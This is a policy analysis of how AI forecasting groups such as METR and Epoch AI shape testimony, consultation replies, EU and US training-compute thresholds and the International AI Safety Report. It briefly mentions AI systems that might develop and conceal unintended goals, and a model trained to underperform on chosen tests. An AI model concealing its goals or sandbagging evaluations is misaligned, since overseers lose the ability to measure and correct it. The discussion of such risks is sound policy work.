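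The size of the November revision seems to have surprised the forecasters too. In mid-August, Lifland and colleagues had written that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. They then calculated from METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. The new methods' central dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028, so the forecast could easily move again.

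Kokotajlo's testimony accurately reported what Kokotajlo believed in September, but the hearing record won't change when the forecast does. A congressional aide who reads the record in 2027 will see the end of 2028 as the forecast date, and would have to know about the group's blog to find the newer one. Painter's counts should stay accurate for longer because they describe a past incident, though new evidence could still change them.

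Testimony can also report how an older forecast turned out. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers founded, did this before a House subcommittee in June 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). In early 2025, researchers had predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at that time, and Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, called the forecast largely on point.

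That fairly describes the trend. The models made about three-quarters of the predicted gain, although they still failed roughly 20% of the tasks, whereas the forecast implied 13%. Meserole also mentioned that Anthropic's newer Mythos model had scored 93%, and presented its abilities as broadly in line with what people could have expected. Including the original prediction let members of Congress judge that claim themselves. Kokotajlo could have done something similar in the September talk by mentioning how the AI Futures Project had graded its own predictions in *AI 2027*.

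### What agencies must do with consultation replies

Legislatures invite a few witnesses to a hearing, while almost anyone can reply to a public consultation. When a US agency proposes a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires it to consider the comments and respond to the significant ones when it issues the final rule. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important objection. An agency usually has no such duty to respond when it is only gathering ideas or asking for opinions on voluntary guidance.

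METR's *Updates* page lists five replies to US government bodies:

| Date | Government body | Subject | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | National Telecommunications and Information Administration | AI accountability | Request for comment |
| June 2024 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Managing risks from generative AI | Draft guidance |
| September 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | Preventing misuse of advanced models | Draft guidance |
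| October 2024 | Bureau of Industry and Security | Reporting on advanced models and computing clusters | Proposed rule |
| March 2025 | Office of Science and Technology Policy | The AI Action Plan | Request for information |

Only one of the five replies concerned a proposed rule. The replies also differ in how easy it is to trace any effect. NIST and the US AI Safety Institute had published drafts, which can be compared with METR's suggestions and the final text. If the institute added advice on getting a model to show its full abilities, as METR had asked, that would be consistent with METR's influence but would not prove it. The Action Plan consultation had no public draft to compare with the final plan.

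In Britain, a parliamentary select committee usually publishes a call for written evidence, which anyone can answer, and then invites some people to speak. Its report cites individual submissions and witnesses, and the government normally replies within about two months. These documents make it easier to trace a claim from a submission to a recommendation and see whether ministers accept it. The European Commission typically summarizes the replies to its public consultations without answering each one. METR's list includes no submission to a UK committee or an EU consultation, although METR works directly with UK and EU officials.

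### METR's reply on the AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what should go into a national plan for AI. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), dated 15 March, described three trends that METR thought the government should plan for. AI systems were completing longer tasks on their own, they were getting better at AI research, and they might develop and conceal goals their makers didn't intend.

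METR drew the first trend from its time-horizon research, which it published a few days later. It told the government that the length of tasks AI could handle had grown more than 100-fold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes. It wrote that if the trend continued, AI would handle month-long tasks "at or above the level of human experts" by March 2030.

Officials would have had trouble checking this from the reply alone. Another 100-fold increase from 30 minutes gives 50 hours, slightly more than a working week, but a month of work is about 167 hours, which needs an increase of more than 330-fold. The phrase "more than 100" was a cautious description of much faster growth. In the full paper by Kwa and colleagues, the horizon doubles every 212 days, which multiplies it by about 390 in five years, enough to reach a month of work.

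The paper also shows that the reply left out some important uncertainty. March 2030 was well inside Kwa and colleagues' range for month-long tasks, but that range ran to early 2031. More seriously, their projection was for a 50% success rate, while METR's reply mentioned only "a given level of reliability". An official could easily have taken "at or above the level of human experts" to mean that AI would do such work dependably.

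METR's evidence on AI research was more modest. On its own benchmark of research tasks, AI systems matched the 37th percentile of human experts. METR recommended that the government start measuring how far leading developers had automated their research, for example by asking for the ratio of compute to labour in their research spending. It also suggested expanding existing Census Bureau surveys. That advice looks good in hindsight, because the AI Futures Project's forecasts later depended heavily on a single estimate of progress at Anthropic.

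The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. METR's four priorities had mixed success:

| METR's priority | The July 2025 plan |
|---|---|
| Work with AI developers to improve security and internal controls | Calls for work with developers against cyberattacks and insider threats, and for high-security data-centre standards |
| Set formal standards for how and when developers test for dangerous capabilities | Calls for government evaluation of national-security risks and for more research on measurement, but sets no such standards for developers |
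| Prepare reporting, oversight and security requirements above certain thresholds | Does not propose mandatory reporting of large training runs |
| Measure the automation of research inside leading developers | Calls for studies of AI's effect on the labour market, partly with existing Census data |

The security recommendation is the closest match, but it is weak evidence that METR influenced the plan. The administration received more than 10,000 replies, and many people were already worried about the theft of AI models. METR itself pointed officials to a RAND framework for protecting them. The White House could have taken the same idea from RAND, an AI company or its own security staff. The overlap on Census data is even weaker evidence, because METR wanted new measurements of research automation and the plan's passage on Census data concerns jobs.

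The lack of a citation doesn't count against METR either. The government had asked respondents to include standard wording allowing it to reuse their replies "without attribution", and METR's reply ends with it. Officials could therefore have copied a paragraph from any of the replies without saying so.

METR's time-horizon trend would have been easier to trace than a popular idea, because almost nobody outside METR had seen it when the consultation closed. The plan doesn't mention it. Officials may have read it and taken the pace of progress more seriously, but showing that would require internal drafts or an account from someone who worked on the plan.

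## Training-compute thresholds in US and EU rules

Since 2023, EU and US rules have used training compute to decide which AI models face extra duties, with thresholds of 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Forecasting groups do not seem to have chosen any of these figures, but their data is now central to the debate over which models the thresholds cover and whether officials should change them.

### The rules and their status

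| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it means | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk | Duties began in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines | 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | The Commission normally treats it as a general-purpose model | Published July 2025, not binding |
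| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer must report its training, security and safety tests to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion rule | 10²⁶ operations | Export controls on the weights of closed models | The Commerce Department announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |
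| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports, plus a published safety framework if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Safety plans and incident reports from large developers | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the EU duties. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Training compute alone does not determine which duties apply. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even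 if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk however little compute its training used.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible for it too. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the usual test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers have until August 2027 to make sure that models on the market before August 2025 comply with the rules.

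Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, also required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, a cluster of that size would take about 29 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the two reporting duties covered roughly the same companies.

### How officials chose the numbers

EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ in December 2023. In the best available explanation, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) write that the figure was "likely" meant to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. Their study, *Training Compute Thresholds*, was written for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, which had supported the legislative process since 2020 and ran the expert group in close collaboration with the EU AI Office. Even the JRC's experts seem to have had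 to infer the reason for the figure, so the negotiators probably left no detailed account of how they derived it.

The historical data fits the experts' guess. Kumar and Manning (2025) report in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that Epoch AI's database contained no models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022 and four in 2023. The database shows which models the threshold would have covered, but this is not evidence that the negotiators consulted the database.

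The US threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was more forward-looking, and looks like an attempt to cover the next generation of models. When Biden signed the order, the largest model with a public estimate was GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's records was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. The researcher Sara Hooker has objected that neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ has a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues don't really dispute this, and agree that regulators should be open about their reasoning.

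The Commission did publish its calculations for the 10²³ FLOP threshold. The preamble to the AI Act treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose. The Commission therefore estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, using the same two methods as Epoch AI. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and only one was below 10²³. A model with exactly a billion parameters would reach 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

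The threshold depended heavily on which models the European Commission chose as examples. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the consultation draft with the final text, gives the originally proposed threshold as 10²². The Commission removed several of the draft's examples that fell below 10²³ because academic and other non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research. The Commission did use measurements to set the threshold, but only after deciding which developers it wanted to cover.

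The JRC study came too late to affect the 10²⁵ figure, since its expert group began work in September 2024, but it is the clearest case of a forecasting group advising officials on a threshold. Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla is one of its four authors, and several of its charts use Epoch AI's data. The experts also contributed to the Commission's guidelines, which adopted some but not all of the study's positions. One of the questions concerned distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

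| Question | Erben and colleagues | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Where should the systemic-risk threshold be? | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵, as in the Act |
| How should developers estimate compute? | With both methods, then average the results | With any method accurate to within 30% |
| Does the compute used to train a teacher model count? | No | No |
| Does the compute used to generate synthetic training data count? | Generally not, if other developers could reuse the data | Yes, unless the data is public |
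| What if a developer merges several models? | Count only the one with the most compute | Count them all |

The guidelines could not have changed the 10²⁵ threshold, because it is set in the Act and the Commission needs a separate legal act to amend it. On the technical questions, the Commission mostly chose a broader definition of training compute and a lighter reporting duty than the experts had suggested.

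### Why a fixed threshold drifts

A compute threshold stays fixed while the compute used in the largest training runs grows. If that compute grows 5x a year, it rises tenfold in about 17 months (log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.43 years). Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x a year gives 15 to 20 months.

The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was about half of GPT-4's training compute in 2023 and is now roughly a fiftieth of Grok 4's. Crossing it has also become cheaper. Erben and colleagues cite one estimate that training with that much compute costs around $7 million, and another that the price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year. Many companies far from the frontier can afford $7 million.

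The study therefore recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶. It argued that 10²⁵ would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. It also suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year.

Better algorithms, however, let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a range of 1.8x to 5.3x a year for existing estimates of this progress, which compounds to between 6x and 149x over three years. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 might therefore match one from late 2023 trained with 6 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It would be far less capable than today's frontier models but still more capable than the models that worried the negotiators.

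Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. Regulators should raise it if they want to find the most advanced models of the day, but lower it as algorithms improve if they want to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability. The Act supports the first aim, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and the Commission does not read this as a fixed level. But a model can remain dangerous after a competitor builds a stronger one. Erben and colleagues reply that society adapts, for instance by using newer AI systems to defend against older ones. That is plausible for some risks, such as cyberattacks on well-maintained software, but much less certain for others.

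Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. Delay has some advantages for developers because they plan training runs months ahead and want to know which rules will apply.

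### How many models will cross

Two forecasts from spring 2025 tried to estimate how many models the thresholds would cover.

Kumar and Manning started with the world's total supply of AI compute. They used two estimates of its annual growth, 6.3x from the historical trend in Epoch AI's database and 3.4x from the compute forecast published with *AI 2027*. They gave the lower estimate three times as much weight, which produced 4.1x. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

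To divide the training compute among models, the researchers used a pattern in data from 2017 to 2023, in which each size class of models received about ten times as much compute in total as the class a tenth its size. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one accounted for about 90% of the training compute. The researchers assumed that the largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's total. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values and reported the median and a 90% interval.

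Epoch AI began with the largest training run instead. It projected hardware spending, the price of computing power and the length of the run, and used these to calculate how much compute the largest model would use. It then estimated how many notable models would appear each year and used the historical pattern to estimate how their compute would be distributed below that of the largest. Its three scenarios differ in how much developers invest, how many models they release and how many of those are close to the frontier. Thirteen staff members gave their own forecasts as a check. The researchers also added up the electricity all these training runs would need. They judged the total for 2030 unreasonably high, so they cut the cost of that year's largest cluster in the median scenario from $300 billion to $200 billion.

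The forecasts for models above 10²⁶ FLOP are fairly close in the early years:

| By the end of | Kumar and Manning: median (90% interval) | Epoch AI: median (conservative to aggressive scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 81 (45–148) | |
| 2029 | | 235 (61–528) |

Kumar and Manning forecast 45 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ by the end of 2025, 77 by the end of 2026 (with an interval of 51 to 119) and 165 by the end of 2028 (103 to 306). The JRC study's projection was much less certain, ranging from 25 to 2,007 models for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. A range that wide would be of little use to a regulator deciding how many people to hire.

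Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weak evidence. Kumar and Manning tested their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside their 90% intervals. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the test years. Epoch AI reports that its approach did fairly well in tests over five-year periods.

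By mid-April 2025, Epoch AI had recorded 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, six of them from the previous two months, and two above 10²⁶. If developers had kept releasing three a month, the total above 10²⁵ would be about 90 by the end of 2026, a little more than Kumar and Manning's median and well inside their interval. This is only a rough check because two months is a short period to extrapolate from. The Act requires the Commission to publish and maintain a list of the models it classes as systemic risks, and that list is a better test than any outside database of how many models the rule covers.

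Both forecasts may include models that the law doesn't cover, because developers may never offer some models in the EU, some of them in response to the rules. But Epoch AI's database misses many models well below the frontier. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, of which only 156 met its criteria for notability. The median forecasts for 10²⁵ are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and the underestimate should grow as the frontier moves further above that threshold.

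Epoch AI counts a base model and its later refinements as one model, and warned that regulators might count them separately. Seven weeks later, the European Commission's guidelines took nearly the same approach as Epoch AI, treating everything a developer builds on one large training run as the same model, so this possible source of error turned out to be small.

The forecasts matter because regulators can examine only a limited number of models. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would reduce the number of models covered, but only briefly. By Kumar and Manning's medians, about 17 models would cross that level during 2026 and 23 during 2027, and the 2027 figure is already more than the 10 to 20 that the JRC's experts thought regulators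 should focus on.

### Tying the threshold to the largest run

Officials could avoid repeated updates by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of it. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models in each year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. A factor of about three would cover 6 to 8 a year, and a factor of about 30 would cover 20 to 24. The intervals are still broad, running from 7 to 35 models for the factor-of-ten rule in 2028.

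The largest known training run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the factor-of-ten rule would put the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. That is five times the EU's current threshold and half the one the JRC's experts recommended.

Erben and colleagues object that this approach would make it harder for developers to plan, let leading companies influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose, and ignore improvements in algorithms. The planning problem seems the least serious. The largest run to date can only grow, so a change in the threshold would usually free a developer from duties rather than impose new ones, unless someone lowered the estimate for the largest run.

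Disclosure is a bigger difficulty, because regulators would need a reliable figure for the largest run in the world, including runs in countries where they have no legal powers. A company that kept a very large run secret would hold the threshold down and leave its smaller competitors with more paperwork. If it announced the run, the threshold would rise and some models might immediately stop being covered. Regulators might have to rely on an estimate from a group like Epoch AI. That estimate would then have direct legal consequences, and companies would have a reason to contest it.

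A regular review could achieve much the same result with fewer risks. Officials would look at the growth trend, choose a number and publish it in advance. If reviews took place every six months, Erben and colleagues would allow for frontier compute to double before the next review.

### Is compute still a good proxy?

The main objection to all of these thresholds is that training compute no longer predicts capability as well as it did. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind made this case in a 2025 article. They write that when the EU drafted the AI Act, 90–99% of training compute went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and more compute at that stage reliably produced a better model. Developers now get large improvements in other ways.

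The clearest example is reasoning training, which comes after pre-training and teaches a model to work through problems step by step. OpenAI's o1 probably started from GPT-4o and used less than 10% more training compute. This training, together with more reasoning time per answer, raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 48% to 77%. According to the paper, the same amount of extra pre-training would probably have changed almost nothing.

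Reasoning training weakens the link between compute and capability, but the AI Act still counts it, along with all other training before deployment. If developers use much more compute for reasoning training, their totals will rise and more models will cross the threshold. However, every operation counts equally toward the total, regardless of how much it adds to capability, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in what they can do.

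Distillation is a more serious gap because much of the compute behind a distilled model does not count. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. If a developer could do equally well with a teacher trained on 10²⁶ FLOP, the student would need only 3 × 10²⁴, well below the EU threshold, and the guidelines exclude the teacher's training. DistilBERT's results may not carry over to current systems, but developers now routinely distil smaller models from their largest ones.

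The total also excludes compute used after release. A model often performs much better with a web browser, coding tools or more compute per answer. Erben and colleagues consider this outside the scope of a rule for model developers, since downstream companies usually decide how to deploy the model. This division of responsibility is reasonable, but it means a model's classification could stay the same while its practical abilities improve considerably.

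The best argument for compute thresholds is that regulators need some way to decide which models to look at before they can test them. Developers allocate compute in advance, and can check the total afterwards and compare it with other companies' figures. Benchmark scores are available only once a model exists, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the chosen tests. Cost is another possible measure, but companies disagree about what to include. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind who set out the objections to compute thresholds in detail still expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models with the most compute. They suggest combining compute with other evidence, such as capability tests.

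A compute threshold is a reasonable first filter if something else finds the capable models that fall below it. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel, but someone has to notice the model first. The now-revoked US order had no comparable route for general-purpose models below 10²⁶ operations.

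Critics say the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is too low because it covers dozens of ordinary models. Raising it would address that criticism but strengthen the other main one, that the threshold misses distilled models and other efficient systems, since many of these are covered now but would fall below a higher threshold. For example, a student model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would no longer fall under the presumption if the Commission adopted the JRC study's recommendation. Raising the threshold makes sense only if the Commission gets better at finding capable models by other means.

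### When a developer and an outside estimate disagree

Suppose Epoch AI estimates that a model was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while its developer calculates 8 × 10²⁴. In the EU, the developer's duties depend on the compute actually used, and Epoch AI's estimate has no legal force. The process normally starts with the developer's own figure.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer should estimate its total training compute before its main training run. If it expects to cross the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining the method. If not, it should keep monitoring its compute while it develops the model. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ might have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

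The two figures in this example are compatible. If Epoch AI classed its estimate as Confident, the 90% range would run from about 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵, which includes the developer's number. The estimate would give the Commission a good reason to ask questions, but it would not prove a breach.

The Commission could then demand documents and compare several estimates. Erben and colleagues suggest checking a hardware-based figure against an operation count. The two usually agree to within a factor of two, so a tenfold gap would suggest a problem. The Commission could also estimate compute from electricity use, or check whether benchmark scores look too good for the reported compute. None of these checks would expose a developer that falsified all its records consistently. Cloud companies' records might reveal the falsification, but the Commission's authority to demand them is unclear, and about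 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk and fine its developer if it finds that the developer crossed the threshold and failed to notify the Commission. The duties apply from when the model met the legal condition, not from the date of the Commission's decision. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

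A developer can also accept that its model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP but argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. It has to provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Pointing to safeguards isn't enough, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks that the developer must manage. If training isn't finished, the developer can submit forecasts of the model's benchmark scores, based for example on how performance has improved with scale. A developer well behind the frontier would have a fairly strong argument, since the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and how the model compares with the most advanced ones at the time.

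California has no equivalent procedure. Its attorney general enforces SB 53 by suing, and would have to persuade a court that a model's training had used more than 10²⁶ operations. An outside estimate might prompt such a case, but the court would probably rely on the developer's own records to decide it.

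## The International AI Safety Report and the OECD scenarios

The International AI Safety Report summarizes research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how to manage the risks. It makes no policy recommendations and, unlike a compute threshold, cannot create legal duties for developers, so officials mostly use it as background. It is one of the few official documents that combine figures from Epoch AI, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the report's chair at the launch of the 2026 edition, the writers hope it will start serious conversations among policymakers.

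### Who writes the report

The governments at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support a shared report on the science of advanced AI. The UK government commissioned it, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it from the start. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each in time for an international AI summit.

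Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how more than 30 writers produced the second edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and a combined draft then went to senior scientific advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organizations. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility for the text. Panel members give only technical feedback, whereas governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line. Bengio's team can therefore publish a forecast that some governments dislike, but a country's place on the panel doesn't mean that its government accepts any particular number.

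The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio 2025) lists nominees from 30 countries, including one from the US Commerce Department. The 2026 edition lists nominees from the same countries except the United States. This absence is awkward because most of the leading developers are American, though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the draft. British officials are more closely involved than others because AISI runs the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

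Forecasting groups contribute people and data to the report. Anson Ho of Epoch AI was in the writing group for both editions, and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu was in it for the first. Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla and the AI Futures Project's Eli Lifland informally reviewed the second. The Forecasting Research Institute worked with the report's team on new forecasts of AI capabilities. None of the listed writers is from METR, but one of the report's main charts comes from its time-horizon research.

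Some intermediaries who use Epoch AI's data also contributed. Two of the four core writers in 2026 were Philip Fox of the KIRA Center and Nestor Maslej, lead author of the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index.

### The evidence on capabilities by 2030

Most of the forecasting groups' figures in the 2026 edition are in its section on how AI capabilities might change by 2030. Epoch AI supplied the data for a chart of the compute used to train leading models from 2012 to 2025, in which the largest training runs exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the report, training compute has recently grown about 5x a year.

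A second Epoch AI chart shows the estimated revenue of major AI companies since 2023. Revenue matters because it helps pay for the growth in compute. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million and expect the next generation to cost $1–10 billion. If revenue disappoints investors, companies could cut their spending, and progress would depend more on better algorithms.

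METR's chart shows the length of software tasks that AI agents complete with an 80% success rate. By late 2025, these tasks took a human about 30 minutes, and their length had been doubling roughly every seven months. The International AI Safety Report projects that if the trend continues, AI will handle tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The 80% horizon suits a report to governments because officials are more likely to care about work that AI usually gets right than work it gets right half the time.

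The Forecasting Research Institute asks forecasters for probabilities of things that no trend line can measure directly. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. The estimate rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Bengio and colleagues do not specify whose estimate rose, but it was presumably the superforecasters', since the specialists started at 20%. Officials can learn something from the gap between the groups, but neither number is a measured risk.

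### What the summaries leave out

The executive summary contains none of these forecasts. It states that by 2030 progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. This avoids false precision but gives planners very little information. The section on capabilities by 2030 opens with its own list of key points, which has more numbers but only some of the caveats.

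| Evidence | Caveats in the main text | What the key points keep |
|---|---|---|
| METR's task lengths | An 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses, and the test tasks lack the incomplete information and coordination problems of real projects | The tasks are "well-scoped", and progress may not extend to other fields; no success rate |
| Growth in training compute | Companies may not earn enough to justify the investment | Capital may be harder to obtain, but only beyond 2030 |
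| Efficiency of algorithms | Limited data makes the estimates highly uncertain | The range, 2x to 6x a year |
| Forecasting Research Institute's probabilities | Specialists and superforecasters disagree | None of the probabilities |

The most misleading wording is in a separate list of developments near the front, where Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably complete some tasks" that take a programmer half an hour. The evidence is METR's 80% horizon, so agents fail at tasks of that length about one time in five. A manager would not call an employee who failed that often reliable, and Bengio and colleagues make nearly the same point in the main text. Adding "about 80% of the time" would have fixed the problem.

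### Two figures for growth in compute

The key points and the main text also give conflicting figures for how much training compute could grow. According to the key points, the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits in energy, chips or data. The main text gives a figure of roughly 3,000-fold if the current trend of 5x a year continues until 2030.

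The larger number is easy to reproduce, since five years of growth at 5x a year gives 5⁵, or 3,125. Bengio and colleagues do not explain the smaller number, 125, but it equals 5³, or three years of growth at the same rate. Most likely, someone counted three years instead of five. Growth of about 2.6x a year for five years would also give 125, but nothing else in the section uses that rate. Bengio and colleagues may instead have chosen 125 as a cautious estimate of what energy, chips and data would allow.

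A technical supplement to the section makes it possible to test both figures. It measures growth from GPT-4, while the key points and the main text measure it from "today". If "today" means Grok 4 (about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, against 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4), the figures imply very different training runs in 2030:

| Part of the section | Growth by 2030 | Implied size of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Key points | 125 times today | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
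| Supplement, existing growth rates | 10,000 times GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Main text | 3,000 times today | 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Supplement, limit set by chip production | 100,000 times GPT-4 | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

The main text's figure is more than seven times what the supplement derives from existing growth. One reason is that the 10,000-fold estimate seems to come from an earlier Epoch AI analysis, which assumed growth of 4x a year from GPT-4's release in 2023. The gap also depends on the starting point. If "today" meant a model just above 10²⁶ FLOP, 3,000-fold growth would give about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, fairly close to the supplement's figure.

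The 10,000-fold increase is probably the best choice for officials who need a single figure, because it at least has a definite starting point. It equals about 400 times Grok 4's compute. The key points and the main text differ by a factor of 24. This error makes the section almost useless for planning power supplies without further checking, though it matters little to someone who only wants to know that compute may grow a lot.

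The passage on algorithms seems to have another arithmetic problem. Bengio and colleagues write that if efficiency improves at the upper end of current estimates, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. The upper end is 6x a year, which would give a 100-fold reduction in under three years and a nearly 7,800-fold reduction in five. Their range fits the lower end much better, since 2x a year for five years gives a 32-fold reduction.

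### The FrontierMath forecast

One of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts, about FrontierMath, already has an outcome. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI systems. The best models solved under 2% of the problems when the set appeared in 2024, and GPT-5 solved about 25% in 2025. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

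The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% by September 2026. They had therefore passed both levels within about seven months of the Safety Report's publication, and the 2030 level at least three years early.

The experts' 50% forecast was much too low. A single early result does not prove that it was badly made, because they thought a higher score was as likely as a lower one. Extending the previous year's gains in a straight line would also have been too slow, reaching 94% only in about 2029. Progress on a benchmark is often fastest in the middle of the scale, after models can solve some of the problems and before only the hardest are left.

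The forecast and the result may not cover the same problems. Bengio and colleagues say the forecast was about "undergraduate-level" problems, but their supplement classes about half of FrontierMath as graduate-level and about a quarter as research-level. If Todd's figure includes harder problems than the forecast did, the experts underestimated progress by even more.

The miss is only weak evidence that the other forecasts in the section were too cautious. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI training because a program can often check the answer. A high score also doesn't show how much AI will speed up research, which is what the 20% and 8% estimates were about.

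### Key Updates between editions

The first edition was out of date before it was published. Evidence collection ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced that a new model, o3, had done far better than earlier models on several difficult tests. On one of them, a test of abstract reasoning, Bengio and many other experts had thought such a result was out of reach. Bengio added a note at the front warning readers to keep these newer capabilities in mind when reading the risk assessments.

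In October 2025 the team began publishing Key Updates, shorter reports between the annual editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The first update covered capabilities and their implications for risk. Since the start of the year, the best scores had risen from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from more than 100 fields, and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath. The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025), followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

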